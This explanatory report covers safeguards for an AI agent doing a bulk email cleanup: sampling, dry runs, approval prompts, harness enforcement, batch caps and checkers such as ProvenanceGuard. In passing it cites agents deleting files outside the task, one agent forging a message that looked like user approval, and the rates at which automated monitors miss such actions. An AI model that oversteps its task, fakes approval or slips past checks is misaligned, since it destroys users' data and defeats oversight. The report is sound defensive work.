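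Checking a larger sample raises the chance of finding an error only slowly. If the list contains ten errors, the probability that a sample of *n* messages misses all of them is roughly (1 − *n*/9,400)^10. To reduce that to 5%, the owner has to check about 2,400 messages, which takes more than three hours at five seconds each. If the list contains only one error, reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes 8,930 messages.

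Grouping by sender helps because mistakes tend to cluster by sender too. If the AI agent treats the letting agent as clutter, it gets all three of the letting agent's messages wrong, and the owner can see this in one row. That row gets as much space as the one for the shop with 1,310 messages, whereas a random sample of 60 messages has only about a 2% chance of including any of the three. If the old mail came from 400 senders, the owner could look at every row in a little over half an hour.

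Grouping messages by sender is weakest when a sender's mail is mixed. The owner won't see a single receipt among 1,310 advertisements in the total unless the report flags it as unusual, and a receipt without an attachment may look like any other message from the shop. The owner could split these groups by subject line or check a sample of messages from each.

### How people treat requests for approval

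A preview helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users approve without reading, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

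The newer article describes a more telling experiment, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

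The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than someone looking at their own mail. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with the automated check. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Even so, 13.6% is so low that asking users to approve each action looks like poor protection for a cleanup that needs dozens of approvals.

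Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans users approve.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied users and tasks closer to those in an inbox cleanup. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

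| How participants gave permission | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approved only actions that a model had flagged | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who were asked to approve each action saw at most 18 prompts and still let through about 40% of the overreach, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason. Some of the extra actions probably sounded helpful. For example, 12 of the 34 people in this group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that was not part of the task. Yan counts an action like this as overreach even if the participant approved it. Some of those participants may have welcomed the extra help, so the figures measure departure from the original request, not harm.

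The rules did worst because they seldom decided anything. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including deletion, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. (Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.)

Plans seem to help mainly by preventing mistakes. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible. A user who has approved a good plan therefore still needs protection while the agent carries it out.

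A better display may not improve people's judgement much either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that an improved interface for reviewing an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. A neat table of senders could have the same effect on a mailbox owner. Length is also a problem. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they sometimes skip an agent's displayed reasoning because there is too much of it, and one often approves requests without much thought when in a rush.

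None of these studies tested a dry run of a bulk email cleanup, but they suggest putting the few rows most likely to be mistakes at the top, since the reader may stop paying attention before the bottom.

### What current assistants show

Some agents already offer a form of preview before they act. Claude Code presents plans for approval. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can ask the user to confirm an action or can hand control back so that the user can change its parameters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In a mailbox, the user could then narrow a search instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The command-line tool iobox states how many messages it is about to trash. A count or a plan gives the user much less information than a list grouped by sender.

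Approval of each action is becoming less common in Anthropic's products. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several paid plans. In this mode, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, also on certain plans. Claude Code users can still choose another default.

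Someone who lets Claude manage a Gmail account may therefore see fewer prompts than before. That could be an improvement, given how people respond to prompts. But Anthropic's safety figures come only from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check recognises a bad inbox cleanup.

The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a central weakness of confirming every action. With a dry run, the user makes one longer decision instead of many short ones. That fits the evidence about fatigue, though a user can also approve a long report without reading it.

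### Enforcing approval outside the model

A user can write "ask me before deleting anything" in the request, but the model may lose or ignore that instruction, as in Summer Yue's case. The harness can enforce the rule because every tool call passes through it on the way to the mail service.

One way to do this is to give the model a tool for proposing a list of messages to trash, but no tool for trashing them. The harness shows the list to the user and trashes the messages only after the user clicks a button. The model can't click that button, and writing a message that looks like the user's approval, as one agent did in the re-enactment of Yue's case, would not trigger the change.

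Researchers have built similar arrangements for other software. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one in which a separate custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user has granted permission and carries out the operation itself. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a service checks each request against a list of permitted actions and resources. The model can't change this list, which the researchers wrote by hand for every task. For a mailbox, the list could come from the approved dry run and permit nothing except one operation on the saved identifiers.

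The harness also has to identify what a tool call does. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by consequence, such as deleting or sending, and then applies the user's rules. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a whole category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

That program reads a tool's description but not the values in a particular call. This would be a problem with Google's `label_thread`, which can both file and trash threads. A ban on deletion would either miss the trashing or block harmless labels, unless the harness also checked which label the call applies.

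When a check can't reach a decision, it shouldn't let the action through by default. *MasDrift* (2026) uses a check that returns match, mismatch or uncertain. If the model that performs the check fails, the result counts as uncertain, not permission.

### Batch caps and holding labels

A cap on the number of messages an agent may change limits the damage before someone notices a mistake, though it doesn't make the mistake less likely. Suppose the harness lets the agent trash 200 messages a day, and the agent works through the 9,400 in random order. If the owner notices after three days, 600 messages are in the trash, including about 4 of the 60 the owner needs. Without the cap, all 60 would be in the trash by then.

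The cap has to cover a whole day or job rather than each call, because an agent can split one large change into 47 small ones. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions Bounded Agents, a system that keeps such a running budget for each session. For calendars, the cap should count meetings and guests rather than entries, because one entry can represent a whole series.

At 200 messages a day, the cleanup would take 47 days, but Gmail permanently deletes trashed mail after 30. The owner couldn't wait until the end to check the result, because the first batches would already be gone.

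The agent can avoid this by moving messages out of the inbox and into a holding label, such as "Delete after 1 March". This tidies the inbox as well as trashing the mail would, but Gmail doesn't delete mail merely because it has that label, so nothing happens if the owner forgets about it. The owner can also find all the messages the agent chose with one search for the label and put them back.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged changes. But a holding label, which marks messages for later deletion, frees no storage, and it exposes a mistake only if the owner notices the message is missing before it is deleted. The owner will notice a missing booking confirmation before the trip but may not look for a lease until moving out two years later, so the eventual deletion needs its own dry run.

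### Checking an action against the request

A harness can also test whether each action follows from what the user said. She and colleagues turned their account of unsupported actions into a checker called ProvenanceGuard. It ignores tools that only read information and examines every other call in three steps:

1. It asks a language model whether the tool suits the subtask that the agent says it is working on.
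2. It picks out the parameters whose values should come from the context and looks for the evidence behind each one.
3. It asks a model whether the context would justify more than one action. It doesn't reveal which action the agent has chosen, so that the model won't simply find reasons for that choice. If several actions are possible, it blocks the call.

The researchers compared this check with asking a model directly whether the action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models. In 148 recorded runs where an agent had taken an unsupported action, mostly because information was missing, asking directly wrongly passed 44.3% of the runs, while this check wrongly passed 2.1%. The improvement was smaller in 62 runs from another benchmark, WorkBench, where vague requests were less common: the share wrongly passed fell from 32.4% to 18.7%.

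The checker also intervened less often in WorkBench runs where the agent had done the task correctly, at 13.0% compared with 31.2% for the direct question. In 34 other runs without any unsupported action, it intervened slightly more often than the direct question, at 14.5% compared with 10.9%, but that is too few runs to tell whether it is more intrusive. The checker cost about one cent per case.

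In a mailbox, the second step can miss a guess the agent made when searching. ProvenanceGuard doesn't check the search, because searching changes nothing. The later call to trash the messages contains identifiers from the search results, and each has a traceable source even if the agent invented the 30-day cutoff used in the search. The third step would have to catch that guess. The checker also relies on the agent's own plan, and She and colleagues acknowledge that an action can fit a plan that has already departed from the request.

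Task-to-scope matching happens earlier, when the agent asks for access. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending the user's original request through a trusted channel to the server that grants permissions. A language model compares the request with the names and descriptions of the tools the agent requests. The server then issues a temporary credential for the tools that match.

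The researchers found that matching became harder as tasks needed more permissions, and they warn that it can grant too few to finish a task. The later *CAPMAS* (2026) uses a small trained model to do the matching. It selected exactly the right permissions for about 91% of test tasks on average, in 17 milliseconds. Those tasks were synthetic, and each permission corresponded to a tool. For an inbox cleanup, even a perfect match would give the agent access to `label_thread` without limiting which conversations it could label or trash.

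### Can a vague request set a limit?

A limit based on a vague request might be just as vague. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about the request "triage these tickets", which gives a goal but no limit that a machine could check. A checkable limit would have to specify details such as the permitted operations, the objects and the time window. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system that grants only the permissions a concrete task implies, such as permission to move a quarter of one bank balance to another account. "Clean up my inbox" doesn't imply any particular operation, so that system would have to grant nothing or guess.

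If a second model makes that guess, its agreement with the agent is weak evidence that the guess is right, because both models may have learned to treat old mail as clutter.

Instead of relying on a guess, a check can treat everything the request leaves open as forbidden. Anthropic describes a user who asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects some by a pattern in their names and tries to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. ProvenanceGuard's third step follows similar reasoning.

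The check still misses some guesses. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) didn't give Claude permission to overwrite the project's history.

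The same check would have trouble telling whether the agent selected the right emails. In the design Anthropic describes, the check receives the user's messages to the agent and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. For a mailbox, it might receive 1,000 identifiers and the label TRASH, which is enough to judge the operation but not to tell that one of the emails contains the lease.

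Forbidding whatever is unclear also means that a vague request accomplishes little until the user says more. Some limits, such as a cap of 200 messages or a ban on permanent deletion, avoid this problem because they don't depend on what "clean up" means, but they apply to a lease and an advertisement alike.

An approved dry run gives the harness an exact list to enforce. If the owner removes 60 messages they need and approves the other 9,340 for a holding label, the harness can check every call against that list without interpreting "clean up". If the owner overlooked a lease they needed, the harness will allow that to be labeled too.
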